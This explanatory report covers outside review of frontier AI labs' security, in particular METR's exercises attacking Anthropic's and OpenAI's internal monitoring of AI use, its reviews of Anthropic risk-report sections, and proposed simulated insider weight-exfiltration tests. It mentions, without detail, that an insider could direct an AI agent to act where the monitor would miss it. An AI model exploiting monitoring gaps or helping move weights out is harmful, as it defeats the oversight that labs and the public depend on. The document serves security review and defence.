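METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. During those months, a METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. In October, METR announced that a similar exercise had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

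An insider could exploit some of the same gaps, for example by telling an AI agent to do something that the monitor would miss. But monitoring is only one of the controls on an insider, and these exercises did not establish whether an employee could get a copy of the weights out of the building.

METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR later got better terms. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated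 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. That review covered the automation of AI research and did not test protection against insiders.

Reviewers with this much access are themselves a risk, because they can do many of the things an employee can. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer should count outside reviewers in its access figures and give them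 permissions that expire, as it does for everyone else.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company says it has now met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report on such models should get a review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and must assess whether the redactions are justified. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at any time, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by August.

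Even a full review of a company's report mostly covers what the company has written. A direct test would give an outside team an insider's access, starting with an ordinary researcher's account and then adding the permissions of someone who can copy weights. The team would try to move a decoy file the size of a real model out of the company, and only a few people there would know about the test.

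In October 2024, Anthropic listed simulated insider attacks among its planned security measures, along with fake model weights to attract intruders. After simulating attacks, a developer could publish how many were attempted, how many succeeded and how long it took to notice each one, while keeping the attack routes secret until it had closed them.
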